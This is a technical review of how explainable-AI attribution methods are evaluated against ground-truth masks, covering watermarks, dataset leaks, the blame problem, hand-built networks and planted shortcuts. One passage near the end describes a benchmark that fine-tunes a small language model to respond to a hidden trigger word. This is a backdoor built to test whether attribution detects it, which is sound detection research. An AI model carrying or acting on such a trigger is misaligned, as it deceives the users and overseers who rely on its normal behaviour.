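Their text experiment used 12,000 beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network was over 97% accurate. It had an attention mechanism, which assigns each word a weight that some researchers read as its importance. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the weight. This is weak evidence that the network barely used them, because it mixes information from neighbouring words before it assigns the weights, so the weight on "beer" in "the beer" may partly reflect the article.

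For values of $r$ above 0.5, Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values of the model's accuracy to calculate the smallest acceptable share of attribution for the edited region. For a perfectly accurate model this minimum is $1.5 - r$, or 60% at $r = 0.9$. The flaw in this calculation is clearest at $r = 1$, where the labels are unchanged. If a model recognises the birds perfectly and ignores the watermark, the watermark should get no attribution, yet the minimum is 50%. This happens because the calculation, like conditional attribution, credits the watermark for the information it carries, whether or not the model uses it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this result is counter-intuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable.

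### What overlap scores assume

The accuracy argument shows only that the model uses something in the mask. It does not show that the model uses all of the mask, that features outside it have no effect, or how much each part affects the model's output.

In the beer reviews, for example, a single article is enough to determine the label, so a classifier could reach perfect accuracy using only the first one. Zhou and colleagues allow for this when they test rationale models, which select some of the words and classify the review from those alone. They require the selection to include at least one article and treat additional articles as desirable.

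Features outside the mask can matter even if the model is always right, because an attribution usually explains the model's numerical score, not just its predicted class. Suppose the score is $10w + b$, where $w$ is 1 if an image has a watermark and −1 if it does not, and $b$ measures background brightness on a scale from −4 to 4. The sign of the score always gives the correct class, but for a watermarked image with $b = 4$ and a baseline of zero, a faithful attribution gives 10 to the watermark and 4 to the background, so only 71% of the attribution falls inside the mask.

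Zhou and colleagues argue that such distraction is small, accounting for at most 5% of errors in models with over 95% accuracy. But counting errors does not measure this kind of influence. One of their edits may also lead a model to use information outside the region. Comparing the centre of a photograph with its surroundings helps a model detect whether the centre has been darkened, so the surroundings act as a suppressor variable. Some of the 31% that SHAP placed outside the regions may therefore be correct.

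Each overlap score depends on a different assumption about these open points. Precision, the share of attribution inside the mask, is valid only if nothing outside the mask affects the output. Recall, the share of the mask that the attribution covers, is valid only if the model uses the whole mask. Rank accuracy is valid only if every feature in the mask matters more than any feature outside it. Cosine similarity between the attribution and a mask of ones and zeros requires all of these conditions, and every part of the mask must also matter equally.

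The following table gives the scores of faithful attributions for three models on an image of 10,000 pixels with a mask of 100 pixels. All three models could be perfectly accurate.

| What the model uses | Share inside mask | Soft recall | Rank accuracy | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the mask, all pixels equally | 1 | 0.25 | about 0.26 | 0.50 |
| The whole mask equally, and 100 outside pixels half as strongly | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
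| The whole mask, with half of it five times as strong as the other half | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.83 |

Even a perfect rank score does not show whether the amounts attributed to each feature are correct. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for molecules, notes that such a score guarantees only that some threshold separates the features in the mask from the rest.

Overlap can also be a poor guide to how strongly a model depends on the mask as a whole. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, studied two networks that estimate from ultrasound videos how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. Experts had outlined the left ventricle, and the share of attribution inside it was 3.55 times that of random maps for one network and 4.20 times for the other. Han and Kim then replaced the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere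 in the scan. This changed the first network's estimate twice as much as replacing a control region of equal size did, and the second network's estimate six times as much. The second network's overlap score was only 18% higher than the first's, but its measured dependence was three times as large.

### Shapes on the same backgrounds

Domeniconi and colleagues satisfy the premise differently, by using *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds that have the same distribution for every class and so provide no natural cue. The six classes are circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty, with random colours, sizes, angles and positions. The test backgrounds do not appear in the training set, so a network cannot benefit from memorising which page went with which shape. The image sets in *XAI-Units* include a similar balanced version, in which every combination of shape, colour and background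 appears equally often.

For six equally common classes, a blind guess is right one time in six, so the limit becomes $q \le \tfrac65(1 - a)$. The networks of Domeniconi and colleagues reach about 99% test accuracy, so they can ignore the shape in at most about 1.2% of the images, which is strong evidence that they use the shapes.

Domeniconi and colleagues go further and call any attribution to the background "definitely an error". But a network finds the edge of a shape by comparing pixels on both sides of it, and one side is background. Empty shapes cause another difficulty, because an empty circle differs from a filled one only inside the ring, where the empty one shows the background. If the mask covers just the drawn line, the pixels that distinguish these two classes are outside the mask. A joint region like that of Zhou and colleagues would include them.

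Domeniconi and colleagues score attributions by cosine similarity with the mask, so if a network recognises triangles by their corners, a faithful attribution would score poorly. They also used the cosine scores, from ten attribution methods applied to four networks, to judge other evaluation measures. Their own measure, ARCC, correlated best with the cosine scores. If the networks use only parts of the shapes, the study may have favoured measures that reward attributions for covering the whole shape.

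### Testing for information outside the mask

The most direct test is to remove the pixels inside the mask from every image, train a new model on what is left, and measure its accuracy on new images. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe this procedure for language datasets in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. If the accuracy is clearly above chance, the features outside the mask are informative. This accuracy also gives a minimum value for $c$ in the limit $q \le 1 - 2(a - c)$.

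Removing a feature can itself reveal the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task where the label is whether an object is on the left or the right. Blacking out the object leaves a black patch on the same side. Similarly, removing a triangle can leave a triangular gap. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) fills the removed area with the average background to prevent this, but the outline could still be visible against a detailed photograph. Covering a square of the same size in every image would hide the shape, though it could also hide a real leak near the removed object.

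Such leaks do occur. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, point out that the objects in the rendered scenes of Arras and colleagues cast shadows outside the mask. Arras and colleagues also provide a larger mask that covers all the objects in the scene. Less information lies outside this mask, but high accuracy then shows only that the model uses some object, not necessarily the one in the question.

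Near-chance accuracy from the features outside the mask does not prove that they are uninformative, because a more capable model might still find a pattern in them. Even if they are uninformative on their own, the model may need them in combination with the features inside the mask. Feng and colleagues hid each label in a pair of code words, one in each of two sentences. Neither word alone reveals anything about the label, but together they determine it. If the mask covered one sentence, accuracy from the other sentence alone would be near chance, yet an accurate model would have to use both.

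A quick second test is to check whether any simple statistic of the input predicts the label. For images, these statistics could be average brightness, blur, border colour or file size. For graphs, they should include average degree, which separates the classes in several motif benchmarks.

*Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (Noyan, 2022) trained a random forest on only eight background pixels from each leaf photograph, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides. The forest identified the plant and its disease with 49.0% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for guessing among the 38 classes. The same procedure on handwritten digits gave 11.7%, close to the 10% expected by chance, so the method does not find leaks in every dataset. A single number measuring the blur of each leaf photograph gave 11.7% accuracy, and still gave 10.0% with the background removed, so the leak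 was inside the leaf area as well.

*Seeing Why* (2026) describes a leak in an ordinary image dataset. The top row of pixels in the leopard pictures had an average brightness of 50, compared with 150 for the other classes. Blanking the border reduced one model's accuracy on leopards to 10%. Attribution maps led to this discovery, but comparing average brightness by row would have found the dark edge without any model.

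Testing on held-out images does not expose such leaks, because the test images usually contain them too. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports this for a detector of AI-generated pictures. All the real photographs had passed through one online service and all the artificial ones through another, so traces of the file processing distinguished the two groups in both the training and the test data.

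If a test finds a leak, high accuracy no longer shows that the model used the mask, but the leak doesn't prove that the model ignored the mask. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) found that language models given the full input often solved cases that models given only part of it got wrong. To find out whether a trained model uses the leak, an experimenter has to test that model. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) took networks trained on complete images from eight agricultural datasets and tested them on patches that were mostly background. Average accuracy stayed above chance for six of the datasets, and for one of those six, WeedCrop, it fell only from 92.2% to 91.1%.

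## When a low score is the model's doing and when it is the method's

A network can get the same low overlap score either because it recognises weeds by the background and the attribution method explains this accurately, or because it recognises them by the plant and the method misreports this. Suppose a benchmark tests one method on 100 networks, of which 80 use the planted signal and 20 use a leak outside the mask. The method is faithful for 80% of each group, and half of its errors on the leak-using networks highlight the planted signal.

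| What the network uses | Attribution | Score against the mask | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted signal | faithful | high | 64 |
| Planted signal | unfaithful | low | 16 |
| Leak | faithful | low | 16 |
| Leak | unfaithful | low | 2 |
| Leak | unfaithful, but points to the planted signal | high | 2 |

The method gets 34 low scores, but it describes the network correctly in 16 of those cases. Two of its high scores occur because its error cancels out the network's departure from the rule. A method that always outlined the planted signal would get 100 high scores, including 20 for networks that use the leak.

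A researcher cannot work out the last column from the scores alone. They would need to find out what each network uses without relying on the attribution being tested, for example by altering the signal and the leak separately and recording how the output changes.

### The blame problem

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) uses the term "blame problem" for cases where a researcher cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is responsible for a poor result. It sorts tests of local attributions into five categories and argues that four of them have this problem. The exception compares attributions with correct scores taken from a model simple enough to read, such as a logistic regression.

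One example uses a synthetic dataset with four clusters of points, each with its own ground-truth mask. The mask for one cluster gives no importance to the horizontal feature, but the neural network trained on these data uses that feature to separate the cluster from its neighbour. A method that correctly credited the feature would therefore lose points.

Tests that remove features have the same problem, according to Akhavan Rahnama. In a photograph of an indigo bunting, LIME might give most of the importance to the bird's body. If the network still recognises a bird after the body is removed, the test counts against LIME, although the network may just be unreliable on altered pictures. This example assumes that the network relied on the body in the original photograph. If it had relied on the head or the surroundings instead, the unchanged prediction would be good evidence against LIME.

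Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, find a similar confusion in tests that add slight noise to an image and penalise a method if its attribution changes. In one of their examples, noise between −0.05 and 0.05 made the network misclassify about half of the noisy images, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. An attribution ought to change when the prediction does, so the paper compares only images for which the network's score for the predicted class is nearly the same. This helps, but a model can give the same output for two inputs while relying on different features. For example, a model that returns the larger of two features gives 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a faithful attribution credits a different feature each time.

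### One attribution method, three networks

With human-drawn masks, as with planted ones, a low score may come from the model or from the attribution method. In an earlier benchmark, Saporta and colleagues compared attributions for chest X-rays with outlines drawn by radiologists, found poor agreement, and concluded that the attribution methods were not reliable enough for medical imaging. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) reply in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* that such comparisons mainly evaluate the model.

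They trained a network to detect lung conditions and explained it with Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions that raise a class's score through the network's last convolutional layer. They then fine-tuned it in two ways, with a penalty that pushed the Grad-CAM map either into or out of the radiologists' outlines. The table shows the results for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and for a widened area around the heart. AUC is the probability that the network gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. The hit rate is the share of X-rays in which the most highlighted point falls inside the outline.

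| Network | Atelectasis, AUC | Atelectasis, hit rate | Widened heart area, AUC | Widened heart area, hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Map pushed into the outline | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Map pushed out of the outline | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The attribution method was the same in every row, so the differences in hit rate came from the networks. The networks may still have relied on the same parts of the X-rays, because the penalty acted on the attribution map and not on what the networks relied on. Heo, Joo and Moon had used a similar procedure in 2019 to fool attribution methods.

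A small calculation shows how this could happen. In a network of this type, the score for a condition is essentially a sum of contributions from different regions, and Grad-CAM displays the positive ones. Suppose that in one X-ray the centre of the chest contributes 4 and the rest contributes 1. Fine-tuning could make the network subtract 6 from the centre and add 6 to the rest in every X-ray. The contributions become −2 and 7, which still add up to 5. The network's output would be unchanged for all inputs, but Grad-CAM would now highlight only the area outside the centre, so the low hit rate would be due to the method.

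Replacing the outlined region and comparing how the outputs of all three networks change would show which explanation is right, but Baniecki and colleagues do not report such a test. Their results show that predictive performance is a poor indicator of the hit rate.

In a larger experiment, Baniecki and colleagues combined three network designs with four attribution methods and measured how far fine-tuning could move the score. One combination was a vision transformer explained by averaging slopes over noisy copies of the image. Its AUC was nearly the same whether they fine-tuned it to move attribution into the outline or out of it (0.724 and 0.723), but the share of attribution inside the outline differed by 0.174. Across all the combinations, the size of this gap depended about as much on the attribution method as on the network design. A score based on the masks therefore reflects both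 together, and Baniecki and colleagues likewise describe the result in terms of a "model–explanation pipeline".

### Replacing the annotated region and the highlighted region

The heart-ultrasound study by Han and Kim does include such a test. For each case, they compared the effect of replacing the ventricle with the effect of replacing the control region:

$$u = |\text{estimate without ventricle} - \text{original}| - |\text{estimate without control region} - \text{original}|$$

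Subtracting the control region's effect removes the part of the change that any replacement would cause. They also replaced the region that the attribution highlighted outside the ventricle, which tests whether the network uses something the experts did not mark. The study covers a video transformer (VideoMAE) and a convolutional network (R(2+1)D), the second of which they also tested on children:

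| | Transformer, adults | Convolutional, adults | Convolutional, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, relative to random maps | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.71 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to control | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Cases in which neither replacement matters | 62% | 13% | 17% |
| Overlap in those cases, relative to random maps | 3.39 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

If a model relied on anatomy other than the marked ventricle and the explanation showed this accurately, replacing the highlighted region would change the model's output and replacing the ventricle would not. This happened in only 3.3% of the transformer's cases and 4.8% of the convolutional network's cases in adults. Reliance on unmarked anatomy is therefore a poor general explanation for the low scores here.

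More often, the score was high without measurable reliance. In the 62% of cases where neither replacement noticeably changed the transformer's estimate, its maps still overlapped the ventricle 3.39 times as much as random maps did. Errors may cancel in these cases. But if the ventricle and the tissue around it carry the same information, the network could use one when the other is replaced, and only replacing both at once would reveal its reliance on them.

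Han and Kim also tested whether overlap identifies the cases in which a network depends most on the ventricle. The AUC was 0.52 for the transformer, about chance, and 0.67 for the convolutional network in adults. Part of the reason may be that the scoring rule rescales each map and keeps the top 30% of its values, so the overlap records where the attribution is highest but not how large it is. A perfectly faithful map would score well even if the network used the ventricle very little, as long as it used everything else less.

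Han and Kim conclude that overlap ranks the models correctly but understates the difference between them. Their results for children contradict the claim about ranking, because the same network design had a higher overlap in children than in adults but depended less on the ventricle. Their comparison of the two designs also mixes attribution methods, because they used Grad-CAM for the convolutional network and a method based on attention weights for the transformer.

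Han and Kim propose reporting four figures beside the overlap: the score of random maps in the same procedure, the effect of replacing the annotated region compared with a control region, the reliability of that effect over repeated random replacements (0.90 to 0.98 in their tests), and the AUC described above. The effect depends heavily on how the replacement is done. When they replaced the ventricle in only the two expert-annotated frames out of 32, the transformer's estimate changed no more than when they replaced the control region. The ventricle was still visible in the other 30 frames.

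### Attributions that highlight an unused tag

A low score is due to the method if its attributions stay the same when the model's reliance changes. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) compared networks that used a planted tag with networks that ignored it. In one task, the networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and the training images of the youngest patients carried a hospital tag.

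To verify the reliance without attributions, they added the tag to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the tagged class. They kept networks that switched more than 85% of the time as tag users and networks that switched less than 10% of the time as normal ones. Then they computed attributions for tagged images in both groups and measured their visual similarity to a map that highlights only the tag:

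| Task and method | Network uses the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Bone age, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Dog breeds, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds, Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

On the dog pictures, a benchmark that uses the tag as its mask would give the gradient method a slightly better score for networks that ignore the tag than for networks that use it, a difference that the networks' behavior cannot explain.

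The similarity measure is doubtful, however. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, applied it to artificial maps and found that pure noise scored 0.965, while an ideal explanation scored 1. They proposed testing instead whether a classifier can tell from an attribution map if the network behind it relies on a planted artefact. For each of three artefacts, they trained 100 networks with it and 100 without it, and kept 30 of each for the final test. The classifier was right for 80% of the maps when the artefact was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing.

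The maps therefore contained information about the networks that the similarity scores did not capture. This doesn't make the maps faithful, because the classifier could succeed using any consistent difference, such as a change in texture far from the artefact. Cardozo and colleagues add that people often cannot see the differences.

### Watermarks that are linked, balanced or absent

Clark and colleagues make the same kind of comparison in their watermark experiment. They trained 25 networks in each of three settings: with the watermark mostly on dogs (the linked setting), with the watermark on half of each class (the balanced setting), and without the watermark. Each setting used five divisions of the data and five random starts.

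The linked networks' drop from 0.92 to 0.79 on balanced data had already shown, without any attribution, that they relied on the watermark. (These figures are AUROCs, the same measure as the AUC in the X-ray study.)

Clark and colleagues then computed attributions for the same test photographs with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of a watermark pixel by the average for the whole image, so 1 means that the area is no more important than any other. The importance figures below are for Integrated Gradients on cat pictures:

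| Watermark in training | AUROC, balanced test data | AUROC, test data without watermarks | Importance, watermark present | Importance, watermark absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to dogs | 0.79 | 0.86 | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Never present | 0.87 | 0.90 | 2.44 | 1.17 |

For the five methods tested, the watermark's presence in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in its importance, while whether it was linked or balanced in training explained only 2–3%. The Laplace filter, which uses no network, gave the watermark an importance of 1.79 on the cat pictures, between the values for the linked and balanced networks. Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions mainly follow visually prominent structures and warn that planted signals that stand out, such as artificial lesions in medical images, may inflate benchmark scores.

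A second experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. When the link between brightness and class disappeared, AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64, a much larger drop than with the watermarks. Four of the five methods gave more importance to brightness in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whatever the training setting. The fifth, Deconvolution, which traces a network's activations back to the pixels, gave extra importance to both bright and dark pictures only when the networks had learned the link.

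### What the watermark figures leave open

Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every attribution score, which may have removed the difference they were looking for. Suppose two watermark pixels each add 3 to the dog score in a linked network, while in a balanced network one adds 3 and the other subtracts 3. The signed values sum to 6 in the linked network and 0 in the balanced one, but the absolute values sum to 6 in both. A signed comparison could have shown whether the watermark pushed the linked networks towards "dog".

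Some of the importance assigned to the watermark in the balanced setting may also be correct. The watermark is translucent, so a network can recover the animal underneath by cancelling the watermark's effect on the pixels. The watermark would then be a suppressor variable, and a faithful attribution should include it even though doing so violates the statistical association property.

The high importance given to watermarks in networks that had never seen one may be partly correct too. These networks' AUROC was 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 when half of the pictures had watermarks, so the unfamiliar pattern affected their outputs. They also differed more from the linked and balanced networks than those two groups did from each other. The training setting explained 10–33% of the variation between the balanced networks and those trained without watermarks, which is hard to reconcile with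 the idea that attributions do not depend on the model.

The 2–3% figure pools test pictures with and without the watermark, so the large effect of the watermark's presence dilutes the effect of training. Among watermarked cat pictures alone, the published means and standard errors imply that the difference between linked and balanced training accounts for about 11% of the variation for Integrated Gradients and about 19% for one version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. Both are larger but still modest, given that only the linked networks failed on balanced data.

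Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour coding so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The networks performed as before, but several methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. The researchers interpreted this as sensitivity to raw pixel values, but a change of baseline would also produce it. Gradient SHAP, for example, used a baseline of zeros, which is a black image in the usual coding and a white one in the reversed coding.

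The study used one convolutional design and five methods at their default settings: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP. It did not include Grad-CAM, which did much better in an earlier test.

### Change the model and keep the image

Yang pasted objects into pictures of scenes, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly. The model contrast score is the average attribution to the object in the object network minus that in the scene network. Both networks receive the same pictures, so a method that only outlines prominent shapes scores near zero. Grad-CAM showed the largest contrast of the feature attribution methods.

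A finer version used ten scene networks. In the first network's training data, a dog appeared only in the bamboo forests, and in the last network's, it appeared in all ten types of scene. Removing the dog from the forest pictures lowered accuracy from 97% to 78% for the first network but only from 95% to 93% for the last. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog fell similarly. Guided Backpropagation kept showing the dog's edges and hardly changed.

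This suggests that an experimenter can work out what a low score means by varying the model while holding the test image fixed, and checking whether the attribution changes with it. The experimenter first has to confirm, by altering inputs, that the models differ in what they use. The baseline and the method's settings should stay the same, and the scores should keep their signs. Each model also needs to be trained from several random starts, because networks trained on the same data can differ.

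For example, suppose that adding a watermark raises the dog score by 3 in one network and by 0.2 in another, and that three methods attribute these amounts to it:

| Method | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 2.9 |

Method A follows the networks and method B does not. Method C's attributions change a great deal but in the wrong direction, so it would pass a test that required only a change. The same weakness affects the common check of replacing a network's weights with random values to see whether the attribution changes. Sarpong and Commey call this check necessary but not sufficient.

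To apply the rule to a low benchmark score, a researcher can train a second network on data without the suspected leak, confirm that it uses the planted signal, and apply the attribution method to its predictions on the original test images. If the score rises, the first network probably caused the low score. If the score stays low, the method or the scoring rule probably caused it. Comparing two networks can show whether an attribution moves in the right direction, but checking its exact amounts requires a model whose computation is fully known, such as one built by hand.

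## Taking the ground truth from the model

Researchers can avoid assuming that training made a model follow the labelling rule by taking the correct attribution from the model itself. Some build the model by hand, so that they know every step of its calculation. Others train a model in the usual way and measure how its output changes when they remove parts of the input. With either approach, the researcher still has to choose a definition of reliance.

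### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues' network, which reached perfect accuracy while ignoring some of the designed features, was trained on only two images. Each was the only example of its class and contained one object in the centre and a smaller one at the edge. The network still classified both correctly when shown only the edge objects, but its accuracy fell to chance (50%) when shown only the centre objects. The experiment shows that a network can ignore designed features and still be accurate, but it is too small to indicate how often this happens with larger datasets.

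AttributionLab therefore sets the network's weights by hand. The network finds the most common colour among several coloured patches on a dark grey background. It detects the colour of each pixel and then counts the pixels of each colour.

The detector uses only ReLU, a standard operation in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. For whole numbers, the function

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

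equals 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>N}$ from $I_{>N-1}$ gives a function $I_N$ that equals 1 only if $x$ is exactly $N$. The detector for an orange with red, green and blue values of 255, 127 and 0 is then

$$C(r,g,b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{255}(r) + I_{127}(g) + I_{0}(b) - 2\big)$$

The result is 3 − 2 = 1 if all three values match and 0 if only two match. Later layers add up the detections for each colour, and a final softmax step turns the counts into probabilities. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, about half as many weights as a small standard image classifier.

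Zhang and colleagues design the images as well as the network. The weights determine how the network treats a pixel, but which pixels matter depends on the image. Because the images contain only the chosen colours and the background, every pixel in a patch matters and no background pixel does. The sign of each patch pixel's effect is also known, since a pixel of one colour raises that colour's probability and lowers the probabilities of the others.

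The mask gives every coloured pixel the same weight, which is correct for the counts but not for the probabilities. For an image with five orange pixels and three blue ones, the network would give orange a probability of 88%. Removing an orange pixel would lower this by 15 percentage points, while removing a blue one would raise it by 7.

A method passes the test if its F1 score, which combines precision and soft recall, is at least 0.5:

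| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | signs ignored | pass |
| DeepSHAP | positive and negative scores tested separately | fail |
| LIME | image segments from the SAM algorithm | pass |
| LIME | image segments from the Felzenszwalb algorithm | fail |
| Integrated Gradients, Occlusion | baseline in the background colour | pass |
| Integrated Gradients, Occlusion | black baseline | fail |
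| Grad-CAM | positive scores only, smoothed mask | pass |

LIME failed with one way of dividing the image and passed with another, so its result reflects the settings as much as the method. The attributions that failed with a black baseline may be correct. AttributionLab can make the network react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do. In this mode, changing the background to black, an unfamiliar colour, changes the output, so attributing the output to the background would be correct relative to a black baseline.

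Zhang and colleagues also used this mode to check evaluation measures that alter pixels. They ranked the attribution methods by each measure and compared each ranking with the one based on the known answer. For Insertion, which adds pixels in order of their attribution, the rank correlation was 0.42 when unfamiliar colours did not affect the network's output and 0.02 when they did. For Deletion, which removes pixels in the same order, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

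### Unit tests for attribution methods

*XAI-Units* borrows its approach from software engineering, where a unit test checks one small piece of a program. The benchmark pairs each of its seven types of tabular data with a hand-built network that behaves in one particular way. In one pair, some features cancel the effect of others.

One of these tests uncovered an error in Captum, a popular software library. The test uses a network in which certain features add the same amount to every class's score. These features cannot affect the class probabilities, so by the Dummy axiom they should receive zero attribution. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, should satisfy the axiom, but Captum's version gave these features a mean squared attribution of 62.9. Captum applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced the figure to zero.

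This result is convincing because every reasonable definition of reliance gives the unused features a score of zero. The definitions disagree in other tests. *XAI-Units* calculates the correct scores by replacing features with a baseline, usually zero, in a fixed order. Suppose that a credit model multiplies salary by 1 for young applicants and by 3 for old ones, and that an old applicant has a salary of 1. In another model, a normal temperature lowers a patient's predicted risk by 5 points, but a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug cancels this effect. With "young" and "no drug" coded as zero, the scores are:

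| Calculation | Salary, age group | Temperature, drug |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scores by the *XAI-Units* formulas | 3, 0 | −5, 5 |
| Shapley value | 2, 1 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Remove one feature from the input | 3, 2 | 0, 5 |

The formula gives the age group no credit, although changing the age group would reduce the output from 3 to 1. Even an exact Shapley value would lose points in both tests. This probably explains why a sampling-based Shapley method had an error of 0.073 on the hand-built interaction model, where Integrated Gradients had none.

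Another test has a similar problem. It is meant to check whether a method gives credit to a meaningful zero, such as a heart rate of 0. But the published formula measures how much the output changes when zero replaces the feature's value, so the correct score for a heart rate of 0 is always zero.

An OR of several conditions behaves like the model that returns the larger of two features, and *XAI-Units* divides the credit equally among the conditions that are true. It provides no correct scores for more general logical formulas because choosing a baseline is difficult. Knowing a model completely is therefore not always enough to determine a correct attribution.

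### An ideal model that follows the mask

*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler hand-made model. The paper's attribution method approximates Shapley values by dividing an image into regions, testing the effect of hiding them, and splitting the most important ones further. Its regions follow differences in colour, whereas the existing SHAP method the paper compares it with uses rectangles.

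They first tested both methods on a trained network, using 574 photographs with outlines of the main object. Because the network might not use the whole object, they repeated the test with an ideal model:

$$v(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Here $S$ is the set of visible pixels and $G$ is the set of pixels inside the outline. The output is the visible share of the object. Each pixel in $G$ adds the same amount regardless of which other pixels are visible, so the Shapley values equal the effects of removing single pixels, and both match the mask.

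With the trained network, the rectangles had done slightly better on one of the four measures. With the ideal model, the colour-based regions did better on all four when both methods could run the model 100, 500 or 1,000 times. This is because the rectangle method spreads credit evenly across a rectangle until it splits it. If 60 of a rectangle's 100 pixels belong to the object, the other 40 receive 40% of the credit until then.

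Rashid and colleagues call this experiment "fully unbiased". It removes any mismatch between the mask and the model, but it still favours regions that follow visible edges, because the ideal model relies on exactly the outline of a visible object. A trained network might instead use a patch of texture that ends nowhere near an edge. The ideal model also has no interactions between pixels, so the test measures how quickly a method approaches the right answer in an easy case.

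### Do the results carry over to trained networks?

An attribution method could fail on a hand-built network because of a peculiarity that training would seldom produce, or pass because the network is unusually simple. *XAI-Units* provides some evidence for this concern. The benchmark also trained ordinary networks on the same data and scored attributions by their mean squared error:

| Method | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained | Conflict, hand-built | Conflict, trained |
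|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.068 |

In the conflict test, the gradient methods did much worse on the hand-built networks than on the trained ones. In the hand-built networks, the cancelling feature switches off a hidden unit completely, so the gradients are zero and neither feature gets credit. *XAI-Units* suggests that trained networks spread the cancellation over many units, so the gradients are rarely zero.

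However, the correct scores for the trained networks still come from the hand-built formula. A network that only approximates the formula may have different correct scores, so its results in this comparison combine training errors with attribution errors, as in planted-signal benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues answer the objection by limiting what the test can prove. If a method's developers claim that it works for every network of a certain type, a single failure on such a network refutes the claim, but a pass proves nothing about other networks. This is a good reply as long as the hand-built network belongs to that type and the method and the mask define reliance the same way. *XAI-Units* adds that only a synthetic model can guarantee agreement with the expected behaviour, and that conflicts and interactions also occur in real applications.

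Hand-building is also limited to behaviour that someone can program. AttributionLab covers no transformers, the design behind today's language models, and *XAI-Units* has no hand-built models for images or text. A compromise is to train a known behaviour into an ordinary network. For text classifiers, Sarpong and Commey recommend planting a word as a shortcut, verifying that the trained model uses it, and then checking whether attributions rank it highly.

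*XAI-Units* does something similar with a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, training it further to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle". A second version received more aggressive training to make this response more reliable, which reduced its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from the original model's 49.8% to 8.0%.

The benchmark compares the attribution to the trigger word with the positive attribution to the other words. Feature ablation, which removes parts of the prompt one at a time, scored 0.078 on the first version and 1.000 on the second. Because this method directly measures the effect of each removal, the low score suggests that removing other words also affected the first version's answer. Checking that a model uses a planted cue therefore does not show that it uses only that cue.

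### Removing parts from the input of a trained model

Measuring a trained model by intervention avoids the question of realism. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, made this possible for images by drawing artificial birds from separate parts. Because they generate the whole scene, they can remove a wing and show what was behind it instead of leaving a black patch. The resulting change in the model's output measures the wing's importance.

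Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the idea to other kinds of data. For an input $x$ and a component $S_j$, the correct score is

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

where $x \setminus S_j$ is the input without the component. They apply the formula to three kinds of data:

- **Black-and-white images.** The birds become silhouettes, and removal turns a part into background. Three of the original 50 classes differed from others only in colour, so 47 remain.
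- **Time series.** Each series records the distance from the bird's centre to its outline, going once around the bird. They remove a part from the image and then compute a new series.
- **Tables.** Each row has three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. "Removing" a feature means lowering it by one step.

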